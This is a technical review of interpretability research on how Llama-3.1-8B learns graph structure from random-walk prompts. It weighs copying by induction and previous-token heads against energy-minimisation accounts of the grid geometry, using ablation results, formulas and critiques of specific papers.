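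| Unseen transitions: keep the walk from ever crossing one edge | The missing neighbour gets more probability than equally frequent words that are not neighbours | It gets no more than they do | A small advantage, which looser copying could produce by reusing what followed similar words; or no advantage after a very long walk, when the missing pair is itself evidence that the edge does not exist |
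| Different task: give examples that map each word to the one two rows below, then ask about a new word | The model answers correctly, although the walk never contained the pair | The model does no better than guessing | Failure by a model that also fails when the prompt states every word's position, or success only on one-step rules, where the answer is an observed transition |
| Override of a pretrained meaning: put the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order | Other uses of the days in the same prompt also follow the new order | Only next-word predictions follow the new order, and other uses keep the calendar order | Predictions follow the new order while both arrangements remain in the vectors, along different directions |

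## Can copying earlier word pairs explain the accuracy?

Park and colleagues considered copying as an explanation and rejected it. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a hypothetical model that stores what followed each word and repeats it when the word comes up again, which they call the memorisation solution. On a random walk, any word that followed "apple" earlier is a valid neighbour of "apple", so the hypothetical model scores 1 at a word that has already appeared and 0 at a word that hasn't.

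### The memorisation baseline

The expected accuracy of this model is the chance that the current word has appeared before. Park and colleagues treat the context as $l$ independent draws from $n$ equally likely words, which gives

$$p_1 = 1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l} .$$

The fraction is the chance that one draw misses the current word, and its $l$-th power is the chance that every draw does. They also tried a slower model that needs to see a word twice. Its accuracy is lower by the chance that the word has appeared exactly once:

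$$p_2 = p_1 - l\,\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l-1} .$$

With 50 words and 50 draws, the probability that all 50 draws miss the current word is $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36, so $p_1$ is about 0.64. The probability that the word has appeared exactly once is 0.37, so $p_2$ is about 0.26.

Park and colleagues plotted both curves against Llama's accuracy on a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25. Neither curve fitted Llama's accuracy, which rose slowly and then much faster. The researchers concluded that the model is "likely engaging in a more intriguing mechanism" than repeating what it has seen.

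They ran the same comparison on hexagonal lattices of 48, 70, 126 and 286 words, where Llama generally scored below both curves. They suggest that this may point to a different underlying process. But a low score is weak evidence against copying, because an imperfect copier would also fall below the one-sighting curve, getting less out of the prompt than a perfect memory would. A score clearly above that curve would be stronger evidence, because the model would be finding neighbours for words it had never seen before, which copying can't do.

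The formula also describes the grid badly, because a random walk doesn't draw its words independently and often steps back to the word it just left. On a 25-word grid, the third word of a walk is the same as the first nearly a third of the time, while under the formula the chance that the current word is among the previous two is only 8 per cent. The long-run average gap between visits to the same word is 25 steps under either assumption, so the walk's quick returns must be balanced by some very long absences. Even a perfect copier's accuracy would therefore start higher on a real walk than the formula predicts and approach 1 more slowly.

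Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, avoid this problem by counting how often copying is possible. They ran graph tracing on 3×3 and 4×4 grids with three kinds of model, with 360 million to 3 billion parameters. The dense models had all their layers trained from the start, the grown models began with four layers and gained copies of them during training, and the looped models ran one block of layers twice. For each of 200 random arrangements of words, they calculated the share of positions at which the current word had already been followed by another word, once or at least twice. They treat these shares as a measure of when copying becomes possible, not as a limit on what a model could learn about the graph. On that reading, a mismatch between a model's accuracy and these shares doesn't rule out copying.

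### Copying that improves with repetition

Both imaginary copiers are perfectly accurate once a word has appeared often enough, but an induction circuit may not be. It raises the score of the word that followed "apple" last time, while the model also predicts other words there, mostly because they follow "apple" in ordinary text. One earlier occurrence may not raise the copied word's score above theirs.

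Suppose that each sighting of a word has only a probability $a$ of making the copier reliable for that word from then on. A draw then helps with probability $a/n$ instead of $1/n$, and the expected accuracy is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{a}{n}\right)^{l} .$$

The table compares this copier with the other two on 50 words. The value $a = 0.2$ is illustrative and was not fitted to Llama.

| Draws | One sighting is enough | Two sightings are enough | Each sighting works with probability 0.2 |
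|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

From 50 draws on, the last copier is below both of the others, although it only recalls observed pairs. On a logarithmic axis, its curve is almost exactly the one-sighting curve shifted right by a factor of five. It stays nearly flat for a while and then climbs steeply, which is roughly how Park and colleagues describe Llama. Their test therefore rules out two very sharp kinds of copying, but not the gradual kinds. A fair test would fit the rate of improvement on some graphs and check the predictions on others.

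The ring is a harder test for copying if the prompt was a plain list of words. In such a list, an unrelated word would follow about half of the earlier occurrences of any word, so the accuracy of a copier that weighted all of them equally would level off at about 52 per cent on a 50-word ring. To do much better, a model would need to distinguish the words that come first in a pair from those that come second. Punctuation between the pairs would make that easier.

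### Removing the heads

On the 4×4 grid, copying could in principle explain the accuracy. After 1,000 words, the average word has appeared more than 60 times, so a perfect copier would score 1, and Llama scores about 0.90. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* uses zero ablation to investigate whether Llama actually relies on copying. This method sets the output of chosen attention heads to zero while the rest of the model runs as usual.

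Arditi removed the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of Llama's 1,024 heads, ranked either as induction heads or as previous-token heads. The accuracies are averages over 16 walks, one from each starting word. As a control, Arditi removed four random sets of heads from outside both top-32 lists and averaged the results. The last column below shows how much of Llama's advantage over chance (18.8 per cent) remains.

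| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy | Advantage over guessing that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 100% |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | 93% |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | 58% |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | 30% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | below 58% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | 16% |

jackransome repeated the last of these ablations and got 28 per cent, or 20 per cent after also removing the directions that hold the map.

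Removing two previous-token heads reduces accuracy about six times as much as removing 32 random heads. This suggests that the heads that score highest on these attention tests play a special role in the task.

Without the top induction heads, accuracy is lower but keeps rising as the prompt grows, whereas it levels off without the top previous-token heads.

### Necessary heads and a sufficient mechanism

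The ablations support the claim that much of the performance depends on heads that behave like parts of an induction circuit. This is a weaker claim than the full explanation in Arditi's conference abstract.

The previous-token result is the less useful of the two for deciding between the accounts, because both accounts predict the plateau. Any model that learns a graph from a walk has to detect which words were next to each other. Even if Llama built a map of the grid and used it to find each word's neighbours, it would still need previous-token heads to collect the pairs, and removing those heads would still stop it from learning.

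The induction heads are more informative, because a model with a finished map would depend less on looking up what followed "apple" earlier. Removing them lowers accuracy a lot, which favours copying. But accuracy keeps rising even without them, so the model still has some way of learning from the prompt. This could be more copying, since the 32 heads are only 3 per cent of the total and other induction heads may make up for the missing ones, as they did in Singh and colleagues' small transformer. It could also be a different mechanism. Removing 64 or 128 induction heads, and comparing the results with removing the same number of random heads, would help to separate these possibilities.

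Blind guessing is also too low a baseline for judging the remaining accuracy. A walk on a square grid alternates between two sets of eight words, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. A model that had learned only which set comes next, and guessed evenly within it, would score 39.6 per cent without recalling any pairs. Llama scores about the same without its top 32 induction heads. The match may be a coincidence, but a score of 40 per cent doesn't establish that the damaged model can still identify any word's neighbours. We could check by adding up the probability that the model gives to each set.

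Zero ablation can exaggerate a head's importance. Suppose a head always adds 5 along one direction and adds either 1 or −1 along another, depending on the preceding word. Setting the output to zero removes both, which may disrupt later layers that have always received the 5, even though the 5 carries no information about the prompt. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, here 5 and 0, so it removes only the part that varies.

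Kapl and colleagues used mean ablation on models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also excluded the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, which carry information about the task being demonstrated, from their induction ranking. Arditi's ranking lacks this safeguard. In the 3-billion-parameter models, removing induction heads hurt the prediction of ordinary text more as the context grew, while the damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens. So induction heads still matter under mean ablation, the gentler method, especially in long contexts. The grown and looped models depended on them more than the dense one did. These ablations were measured on ordinary text and few-shot tasks, so they don't show how much of Arditi's effect on the grid would remain if it were tested the same way.

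The random control is also limited because previous-token heads may be useful for almost everything a language model does, whereas many random heads may do little on any given prompt. A stricter control would remove other heads that are equally important for ordinary text and test whether graph-tracing accuracy falls as much.

None of these improvements would show that copying alone can produce Llama's accuracy. To test that, experimenters would have to do roughly the reverse, keeping the induction circuit intact while fixing the other heads at their average outputs, and check whether accuracy stays near 0.90. Singh and colleagues did something similar with single induction heads in their small transformer.

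Comparing the model's predicted probabilities with the word-pair counts could also help distinguish copying from inferring the graph. Suppose "apple" has appeared 20 times, followed by "bird" 14 times and "house" 6 times. A model that only copied earlier pairs would give "bird" a probability of 0.7 and "house" 0.3. A model that had inferred the graph, and that the walk picks neighbours at random, would give each 0.5. Both would score perfectly on rule-following accuracy, so the accuracy curves would not show this difference.

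### Claims that models do more than copy

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on a 6×6 grid. The model reads a random walk and then a five-word test walk, which is new in some prompts and has already appeared once, near the beginning, in others. With a short context, the model gives neighbours and non-neighbours similar scores, but with a long one it learns the graph. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model is "not relying solely on a copy mechanism" and uses a learned representation of the graph.

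However, an induction circuit can copy from individual word pairs, even if the five words never appeared in that order. The test walk has four steps and the grid has 60 edges, so a long enough earlier walk will usually have included all four steps in other contexts. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the copying of whole sequences, but it would be evidence against the copying of pairs only if the earlier walk had avoided the steps in the test.

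Kowalyshyn and colleagues base their argument on how quickly a model learns when a grid and a ring compete in the same prompt. They measure a graph's complexity by the number of bits needed to list its edges:

$$C(G) = |E|\,\lceil \log_2 |V| \rceil ,$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $|V|$ the number of words. A 4×4 grid comes to 24 × 4 = 96 bits, and a ring of 16 words to 16 × 4 = 64. They then fit the model's accuracy with a formula that includes a penalty for complexity. Induction heads, they argue, collect transitions in the same way whatever the graph looks like, so the penalty should be close to zero if the model only copies. They find that it isn't.

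This argument is more direct than the one from the memorisation curves, but it assumes that copying works equally well on both graphs. A walk on the 16-word ring has 32 transitions, each recurring every 32 steps on average, while the grid has 48, each recurring every 48 steps. A copier that improves with repetition could therefore do better on the ring without any bias toward simple graphs. Kowalyshyn and colleagues let the speed of learning differ between the graphs, which may absorb part of this effect. But with only two graphs, the fitted penalty could also reflect some other difference between them. Comparing graphs with the same number of edges per word but different layouts would be a better test, as would applying the same fitting procedure to a simulated copier.

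## Can mixing in the previous word produce the geometry?

A model could copy word pairs perfectly without arranging the words in a grid, so copying alone doesn't explain the map. Park and colleagues derive the map from energy minimisation, while Arditi derives it from what previous-token heads do on any random walk. The two derivations give almost the same map.

### Energy minimisation and the spectral embedding

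Park and colleagues hypothesise that the model implicitly searches for an arrangement with low Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between neighbours. To work out what such a search would find, they break an arrangement into patterns. A pattern gives each word one number, and the squares of the numbers add up to 1. The pattern with the lowest energy, $z^{(1)}$, gives every word the same number, so its energy is zero. The next, $z^{(2)}$, has the lowest energy of all patterns at right angles to $z^{(1)}$, $z^{(3)}$ has the lowest energy of those at right angles to both, and so on.

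On a line of words, $z^{(2)}$ increases from one end to the other. On the 4×4 grid, $z^{(2)}$ can increase from left to right and $z^{(3)}$ from top to bottom, so plotting each word with these two values as its coordinates draws the grid. This standard way to draw a graph is called a spectral embedding.

Their theorem connects these patterns to PCA. Minimising the energy without constraints would put every word in the same place, so the theorem requires the arrangement to vary in several independent directions, with strengths (singular values) of at least $\epsilon_1 > \epsilon_2 > \dots > \epsilon_s > 0$. Under that condition, the lowest-energy arrangement has $z^{(2)}$ as its first principal component, $z^{(3)}$ as its second, and so on.

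The proof uses the fact that any arrangement is a sum of perpendicular patterns $u_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$, and its energy is $\sum_k \sigma_k^2 E(u_k)$. The energy is lowest when each strength takes its minimum permitted value and the greatest strengths go to the patterns with the lowest energy. The strongest pattern is then the constant one, $z^{(1)}$. PCA removes it by subtracting the mean, which leaves $z^{(2)}$ and $z^{(3)}$ as the first two principal components.

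Park and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by calculating the cosine between each component and its predicted pattern, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column below gives the average for a random pattern.

| Graph | First component and $z^{(2)}$ | Second component and $z^{(3)}$ | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 16 words | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.21 |
| Ring, 10 words | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.27 |
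| Hexagonal lattice, 30 words | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0.15 |

They used the last layer for the grid and the lattice, but layer 10 for the ring, because the ring was visible there.

The lower figures for the lattice may understate the match. Rotating a plot by 42 degrees leaves its shape unchanged but lowers both cosines from 1 to 0.74. On a ring or a square grid, $z^{(2)}$ and $z^{(3)}$ have the same energy, so any rotation of the pair is equally valid and the cosines depend on which rotation the researchers choose. Comparing the plane spanned by the first two components with the plane spanned by the two patterns would avoid this problem.

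The theorem describes what PCA would show if the model minimised the energy. A good match is therefore consistent with energy minimisation, but any other process that favours the same patterns would produce an equally good match.

### One round of mixing

Arditi proposes a much simpler process and illustrates it with a toy model. It starts with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, one for each word on the grid. PCA of these vectors shows a shapeless cloud. The model then adds to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors:

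$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{d_i}\sum_j A_{ij}\, e_j ,$$

where $d_i$ is again the number of neighbours of word $i$. After this one step, PCA shows a clear 4×4 grid.

The formula models how a previous-token head changes averaged vectors. At each position, the head adds information about the preceding word, which is always a neighbour of the current word on a random walk. "Bird" and "house" come before "apple" about equally often over many occurrences, so the average for "apple" contains "apple" plus roughly equal amounts of "bird" and "house".

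Arditi's post shows the effect by simulation, but doesn't include the derivation below or the figures based on it. Mixing multiplies the set of word vectors by $I + P$, where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities. If a pattern $f$ assigns a number to each word, multiplying it by $P$ replaces each number with the average of its neighbours' numbers. For some patterns, this averaging only rescales $f$, so $Pf = \lambda f$. If such a pattern changes slowly from word to word, each number is close to its neighbours' average and $\lambda$ is close to 1. If it changes sign at every step, $\lambda$ is −1. Mixing adds the average to the original, so it multiplies the pattern by $1+\lambda$.

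Random vectors with 4,096 coordinates are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length, so every pattern has about the same variance before mixing. After mixing, a pattern's variance is proportional to $(1+\lambda)^2$. PCA orders directions by variance, so the smoothest patterns now come first. On a ring of ten words, the patterns are waves, and a wave with $k$ full cycles has $\lambda = \cos(2\pi k/10)$.

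| Pattern on the ring | $\lambda$ | $(1+\lambda)^2$ | Expected share of variance before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle (two patterns) | 0.81 | 3.27 | 22% | 60% |
| Two cycles (two patterns) | 0.31 | 1.71 | 22% | 31% |
| Three cycles (two patterns) | −0.31 | 0.48 | 22% | 9% |
| Four cycles (two patterns) | −0.81 | 0.04 | 22% | under 1% |
| Alternating signs (one pattern) | −1 | 0 | 11% | 0% |

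The two one-cycle patterns are a sine and a cosine, and plotting one against the other draws a circle.

The distances change in the same way. If each original vector has length 1, the squared distance between any two words is 2 before mixing. After mixing, it is 1 for neighbours, 2.5 for words two steps apart, and 3 for all other pairs. Words three steps apart are therefore as far from each other as words five steps apart, but the whole ring still appears in PCA. Mixing also lowers the Dirichlet energy, as a fraction of the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words, from 0.22 to 0.09.

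Words on the 4×4 grid have different numbers of neighbours, so $(1+\lambda)^2$ is only approximate there. Calculated directly, the first two components account for 37 per cent of the variance after mixing, compared with 13 per cent before. Their cosines with the spectral embedding are about 0.99, higher than the 0.95 measured in Llama.

The toy model also reproduces a flaw in the real map, where Park and colleagues saw crowding around the edge. The toy model's outer rows are about 20 per cent narrower than its inner rows. Park and colleagues attributed the crowding to the walk visiting the inner words more often, but the toy model counts every word once and still shows crowding, because words at the edge have fewer neighbours.

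The two explanations are also mathematically close. Moving every word halfway towards the average of its neighbours lowers the energy, and doubling the result gives Arditi's formula. A model that mixes in neighbours therefore moves towards lower energy, whether or not it has a mechanism for finding the graph's structure. Both the semantic and statistical accounts predict the match with the spectral embedding, so the match can't be used to choose between them.

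### Could the map encode the next word instead?

A word's late-layer vector might also encode the words the model is about to predict. If it encoded only those words, and the predictions were perfect, it would be the average of the neighbours' vectors, excluding the word's own. Each pattern's variance would then be proportional to $\lambda^2$ instead of $(1+\lambda)^2$, so the sign of $\lambda$ would no longer matter and the alternating pattern would have the largest variance.

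On the ring of ten, that pattern alone would account for 25 per cent of the variance, more than any other. The squared distance would be 1 between neighbours but only 0.5 between words two steps apart, because neighbours on this ring share no next words, while words two steps apart share one of their two. The same happens on a square grid, where the first component would separate the two sets of words between which the walk alternates.

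Llama's first two components show a grid, so the map can't come from encoding the next word alone. The word's own vector has to contribute. But combining the word with its predicted successors would produce the same map as combining it with its predecessors, because a long walk on an undirected graph has the same statistics in both directions. Averaged vectors therefore can't distinguish the two, however precisely researchers measure them.

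One-way edges could separate them, but not on every graph. On a one-way ring, each word has one predecessor and one successor, and adding either produces the same set of distances. To separate them, the graph needs words that share predecessors but not successors, as in the earlier example where "milk" and "sand" each led to a different word. With perpendicular vectors of length 1, adding the previous words gives a squared distance of 2 between "milk" and "sand", while adding the next words gives 4. Park and colleagues and Arditi used only undirected graphs, so their averages do not settle the question.

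### Evidence from Llama's activations

In Arditi's ablations, the PCA plot of Llama's averaged vectors still resembles the grid after removing the top 32 induction heads, but the words lose their visible spatial order after removing the top 32 previous-token heads instead.

In the first result, removing the induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the map remained. The map therefore doesn't depend on the model predicting well, which is evidence against the idea that it encodes predictions. The second result is what mixing would produce, but, like the accuracy plateau, it also fits the semantic account.

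Both results are based on visual inspection of plots. Arditi reports no energy or distance correlation for the damaged models and shows no plot with 32 random heads removed, although the accuracy experiment includes that control. Setting 32 heads to zero might disorganise late-layer vectors for reasons unrelated to mixing.

Partial ablations would be more informative. If the heads add only a fraction $a$ of the neighbours' average, the variance of each pattern becomes proportional to $(1+a\lambda)^2$. On the ring, the two circular patterns would account for 60 per cent of the variance at $a=1$, 44 per cent at $a=0.5$ and 31 per cent at $a=0.2$. The ranking of the patterns by variance stays the same for any positive $a$ up to 1. Removing previous-token heads one at a time should therefore fade the map gradually, without changing its shape until other variation in the vectors obscures it. Arditi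 also ran the smaller ablations, so a natural extension would be to measure the geometry numerically at each step.

Individual activations provide more direct evidence. Arditi placed the vectors from the last 200 positions of a 1,400-word walk on the map made from the averages. Vectors for the same word form separate clusters depending on the preceding word, and each cluster tends to lie between the averages for the two words. So information about the previous word is still present at layer 26, in the same plane as the map, but averaging hides it.

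This confirms that mixing happens, but not that it creates the grid. If the model had already arranged the words in a grid by other means, and a previous-token head then copied in some of the preceding word's vector, the clusters would still lie between the two averages. To find out whether the grid came first, an experimenter has to remove the previous word's contribution and look at what remains.

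*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a check of this kind on a different problem. A student model was trained on text governed by a hidden state that moved among eight positions on a ring. The averages for the eight states formed a ring on the first two components, but short-term memory of earlier states could explain it. The researchers therefore recalculated the averages using only the part of each document before the state first changed. The ring disappeared from the first two components but remained in lower ones, where the true order of the states explained more variance than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In that model, memory of recent states had made a real but weaker structure look dominant.

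The student learned its ring during training, so the result may not carry over to a graph learned from a prompt. To run a similar check on graph tracing, an experimenter could present each word directly after the same neutral word, following a long walk, so that previous-token heads add the same thing to all 16 vectors. If the grid remained, other heads would have to be retrieving information about the neighbours from earlier in the prompt. If it vanished, the grid would depend on the word that came just before.

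*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) includes a related control, comparing a model's representations with those expected from a predictor that uses only the last $k$ tokens. For graph tracing, a baseline that uses only the current and previous words would reproduce the map, so the map alone is not evidence that the model uses any earlier words.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues raise a different objection to explanations based on local statistics. When walks on a grid and a ring alternate in one prompt, they find the two structures in orthogonal subspaces, and they argue that local transition statistics would blend them. But mixing in the previous word need not blend the structures if the averages for the grid and ring stretches are calculated separately, because within each stretch the previous word comes from one graph. The orthogonality could also arise without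 a special mechanism, because two uncorrelated patterns over the same words lie along orthogonal directions when the word vectors are orthogonal.

### What real attention heads copy

Arditi's formula adds the neighbours' vectors unchanged, but a real attention head first multiplies them by $W_O W_V$. In Llama-3.1-8B, the result can vary in at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions, so a single head cannot pass on the whole vector. Arditi acknowledges this, and also that the real network has many heads and MLPs acting over many layers, while the toy model has a single step.

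The simplification affects more than the strength of the effect. Suppose the copied version of each word's vector has the same length as the original and a cosine of $s$ with it, while all vectors belonging to different words are perpendicular. The variance of each pattern on the ring is then proportional to

$$1 + 2s\lambda + \lambda^2 .$$

With $s=1$ this is Arditi's $(1+\lambda)^2$. With $s=0$, the copy shares no direction with the original, so the middle term disappears and the alternating pattern comes first. The same heads would still attend to the previous word and supply the input for the induction circuit, but the plot would show two alternating classes instead of a ring.

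On the ring of ten, the circular patterns come first once $s$ exceeds about 0.1, so even a small positive overlap would be enough. A negative overlap would favour the alternating pattern. Arditi did not measure the overlap, but researchers could estimate it by applying the previous-token heads' matrices to Llama's word vectors and comparing the results with the originals. This would test the neighbour-mixing hypothesis without ablation.

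Arditi's experiments are also limited to one model and the 4×4 grid. The ring is a useful second case. If its prompt was a plain list of words, only the second word of each pair reliably followed a neighbour. The unrelated words before the first words average out to nearly the same vector for every word, and PCA removes that vector. This halves the strength of the mixing, but the circular patterns should still be the top principal components, with 44 per cent of the variance instead of 60. Mixing can therefore explain the ring in principle, but checking that figure requires knowing the exact prompt format.

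### Why does the grid appear late?

Timing is the hardest problem for the mixing hypothesis, as Arditi recognises. Previous-token heads work from the second word of the prompt, whereas the grid becomes clear only after many hundreds of words.

Park and colleagues average over a window of fixed length, so each word's average includes about as many preceding neighbours after 200 words as after 1,400. If the map came only from mixing in the previous word, it should be equally clear at both points. In Llama it isn't, so something else must change as the prompt grows.

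Arditi suggests that a theory by Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, may give a more complete account. Yang and Tanaka also co-wrote Park and colleagues' paper, but here they and Hu attribute both the map and the falling energy to repeated averaging by attention. They argue that energy minimisation is not the fundamental cause of the map.

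Their model is a simplified transformer in which attention at each layer is a mixture of four kinds. From the word $x$, it can go to earlier occurrences of $x$, to earlier occurrences of its neighbours, to all earlier words, or to the first token of the prompt. With enough context, the vector for $x$ changes from one layer to the next as follows, before the MLP acts on it:

$$z'_x = \rho_A z_x + \rho_B\,\frac{\sum_{y \sim x}\pi_y z_y}{\sum_{y \sim x}\pi_y} + c .$$

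Here $y \sim x$ means that $y$ is a neighbour of $x$, $\pi_y$ is the share of the walk spent at $y$, and $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the amounts of attention to the word itself and to its neighbours. The vector $c$ collects the other two kinds of attention and is the same for every word, so PCA removes it. The rest is Arditi's mixing step, except that more frequent neighbours get more weight. Arditi compares this mixing to graph convolution, which some neural networks use to combine each node's data with its neighbours'.

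Within a layer, the vector at position $k$ therefore approaches a fixed vector for its word, with an error of at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{k}$. Across layers, repeated averaging strengthens the smooth patterns relative to the rough ones. On the ring of ten, with equal weights and no MLPs, the circular patterns account for 60 per cent of the variance after one round of mixing, 77 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three. Yang and colleagues prove that the rough patterns vanish relative to the smooth ones as first the context length and then the number of layers goes to infinity, provided the MLPs don't favour the rough patterns enough to cancel the effect.

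The theory accounts for several of Park and colleagues' observations. Pretrained similarities between words are mostly rough on a randomly assigned graph, so they fade with depth. The energy falls because the rough patterns shrink, but it doesn't reach zero because the smooth ones remain. Yang and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, after adjusting for the overall size of the vectors, energy in the two smoothest directions rose across layers while total energy fell. The theory also attributes the crowding around the edge to the factor $\pi_y$, though the toy model shows that crowding can arise without that factor.

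They also tested a prediction about noise by giving each step of the walk a 1 per cent chance of jumping to a random word. With a long enough context, the model's output no longer contained such jumps. This is consistent with averaging, but a model that favoured the most frequent successor would also filter out the errors. In 1,000 words on the 16-word grid, a given false transition would nearly always occur at most once, while a given true one would occur about 20 times.

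The $\sqrt{k}$ in the theory could explain part of the delay. If heads average over the whole prompt, their estimate of each word's neighbourhood improves as the prompt grows, even though the researchers' window stays the same. Between 200 and 1,400 words, the bound on the error falls by a factor of about 2.6, which might be enough to make the grid visible. But the constant in the bound is unspecified, so the theory can't predict when that should happen. A steadily shrinking error also doesn't explain the case in which Lepori and colleagues saw the geometry appear early and later degrade.

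A larger difficulty is that the theory assumes heads already attend to a word's neighbours, which means that the model has somehow identified them. In the actual task, the model has to discover the neighbours from the prompt, and that may be what takes hundreds of words. The proof skips this early stage by starting every sequence with one pass through the entire vocabulary.

To support the assumption, Yang and colleagues report that more than 72 per cent of Llama's attention goes to the word itself, its neighbours or the first token. This is weaker support than it seems, because attention to the first token is unrelated to the graph, and perfectly uniform attention on the 4×4 grid would put about 28 per cent on the word itself and its neighbours. All of a previous-token head's attention also counts toward the figure, because the previous word is always a neighbour. But such a head breaks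 a condition of the theorem, which requires attention to be spread over all of a word's neighbours in proportion to their frequency.

So the theory does not simply complete Arditi's explanation, because it describes heads that gather neighbours from the whole prompt, while Arditi describes heads that attend to the previous position. The theory's heads are closer to induction heads, which Yang and colleagues say their attention pattern generalises. But the grid survived when Arditi removed the top 32 induction heads, so if this kind of averaging builds the grid, other heads must do much of the averaging.

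The two mechanisms also lead to different predictions about single activations. In the theory, all vectors for "apple" converge as the context grows, and the bound on their spread falls by a factor of four between the 100th and the 1,600th word. With previous-token mixing, the spread stays constant because each vector reflects the word that came before it. Arditi's clusters show that the vectors still depend on the preceding word after more than 1,000 words, whereas in the theory's limit this dependence disappears. Both mechanisms could be at work, with previous-token heads producing the clusters and slower averaging sharpening the grid. Measuring the spread at several context lengths, with and without each type of head, would show how much each contributes.

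## Does the model use the geometry to predict the next word?

Even if previous-token heads produce the grid, later layers might still use it to find the valid next words. Park and colleagues and the blogger jackransome tested this by changing the vectors along the directions that contain the grid, and the model's predictions changed a great deal. It is much less clear that the predictions changed because a word had moved on the grid.

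### Moving a word to another node

Suppose the prompt ends with "apple", which is in one corner of the grid, and we want to move its vector to the opposite corner, where "phone" is. Park and colleagues average the vectors for "phone" over the last 200 positions. They then change the final "apple" vector so that its values on the first two principal components match those of the average, leaving the rest unchanged. If the model uses position on the map to predict the next word, it should now predict "code" or "mango", the neighbors of "phone".

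They ran this on 1,000 random contexts, moving the last word to every other node in turn, and repeated it with three components. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target node.

| Graph | Null intervention | Random vector | Two components | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Grid | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

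On the grid, the total probability on the target's neighbours rose from 0.16 to 0.55 when the edit used two components, and to 0.65 when it used three. For comparison, Llama assigns about 0.90 to the current word's own neighbours late in a long prompt. The edit therefore redirects much of the prediction, but not all. Park and colleagues call their method "rather rudimentary" and present the experiment as a proof of concept.

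The baselines are above zero because nodes share neighbours. A model that predicts "bird" after "apple" is also counted as correct when the target is "milk" or "car". On a ten-word ring, a model that always predicted a neighbour of the current word would score 0.11, and one that predicted words at random would score 0.20. The reported baseline is 0.20, so before the edit Llama was apparently not predicting the current word's neighbours. Perhaps the last word was often the second of a pair, after which any word can follow. In that case, the edit on the ring created a preference instead of redirecting an existing one, and the grid is the better test.

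The lattice results also contain what looks like a misprint. With two components, the paper reports 0.32 as the share of cases with a valid neighbour among the top three predictions, and 0.69 as the average combined probability of all valid neighbours. These figures are incompatible, because a word on the lattice has at most three neighbours. If none of them is in the top three, their combined probability is at most 0.5, so the average can be at most 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. The three-component row has the same problem, and swapping the two figures in each row resolves it. The top-1 figures in the table above are unaffected.

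Adding a third component raised the hit rate by 11 to 16 percentage points, which is a little surprising because two coordinates already fix a word's place on a ring or a square grid. The map may be curved, so that two components don't capture it fully. A simpler possibility is that the third component makes the edited vector look more like the target word's vector.

### Deleting the map

In an informal replication published as a blog post, jackransome deleted the map instead of moving a word on it. He first ran ten random walks over the same words in the same places, took the first two principal components from each, and ran PCA again on the resulting 20 directions. Three directions accounted for 93.3 per cent of their variation. He then removed these three directions from Llama-3.1-8B's activations on ten 1,500-word prompts with the same layout.

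| Removed | Rule-following accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Random three-dimensional subspace | 89.7% |
| Three directions holding the map | 69.5% |
| Top 32 "copy heads" | 28% |
| Top 32 "copy heads" and the three directions | 20% |
| (Guessing among the 16 words) | (18.8%) |

Removing the map's directions reduced the model's advantage over guessing by about 28 per cent. jackransome concludes that these directions contribute causally to the model's performance but don't fully account for it, possibly because PCA misses other parts of the representation.

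"Copy heads" is his own term for the heads that mix in neighbours, and he quotes a fall to 55 per cent when the top two are removed. Both details, and his own figure of 28 per cent, fit the ablations of previous-token heads in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* better than those of induction heads. He also misstates an important result of that work, writing that ablating the induction heads destroyed both the performance and the geometry. Arditi found that the grid survived this ablation and disappeared only when the previous-token heads were ablated.

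From the combined ablations, jackransome infers that the geometry is a significant part of how the copy heads contribute to performance. The drop from 28 to 20 per cent doesn't fit that reading well. With the top 32 previous-token heads gone, the words have already lost their visible arrangement, so deleting the map's directions should make little difference if those directions matter only because they hold the map. Some of the map may survive in a form that the plots don't show, or the directions may also carry something else that the model needs. But the eight-point drop is weak evidence, because both scores are close to guessing and he describes no random-subspace control for the combined case.

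### Place on the map or identity of the word?

The most likely candidate for that something else is the word's identity. Each word has its own position on a grid or ring, so the coordinates that place "phone" in its corner also identify it as "phone". Giving "apple" those coordinates may make the model treat the current word as "phone". The model would then predict "code" and "mango" even if it had never formed a map.

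An ordinary induction circuit would produce this effect. If an edit in an earlier layer makes an induction head's query resemble the query for "phone", the head copies what followed "phone" earlier in the prompt. An edit made after the induction heads have acted could also produce the effect, because the late-layer average for "phone" may already contain predictions of the words that usually follow it. Park and colleagues describe the edit for a generic layer and don't say which layer they used, so we can't tell which mechanism was possible.

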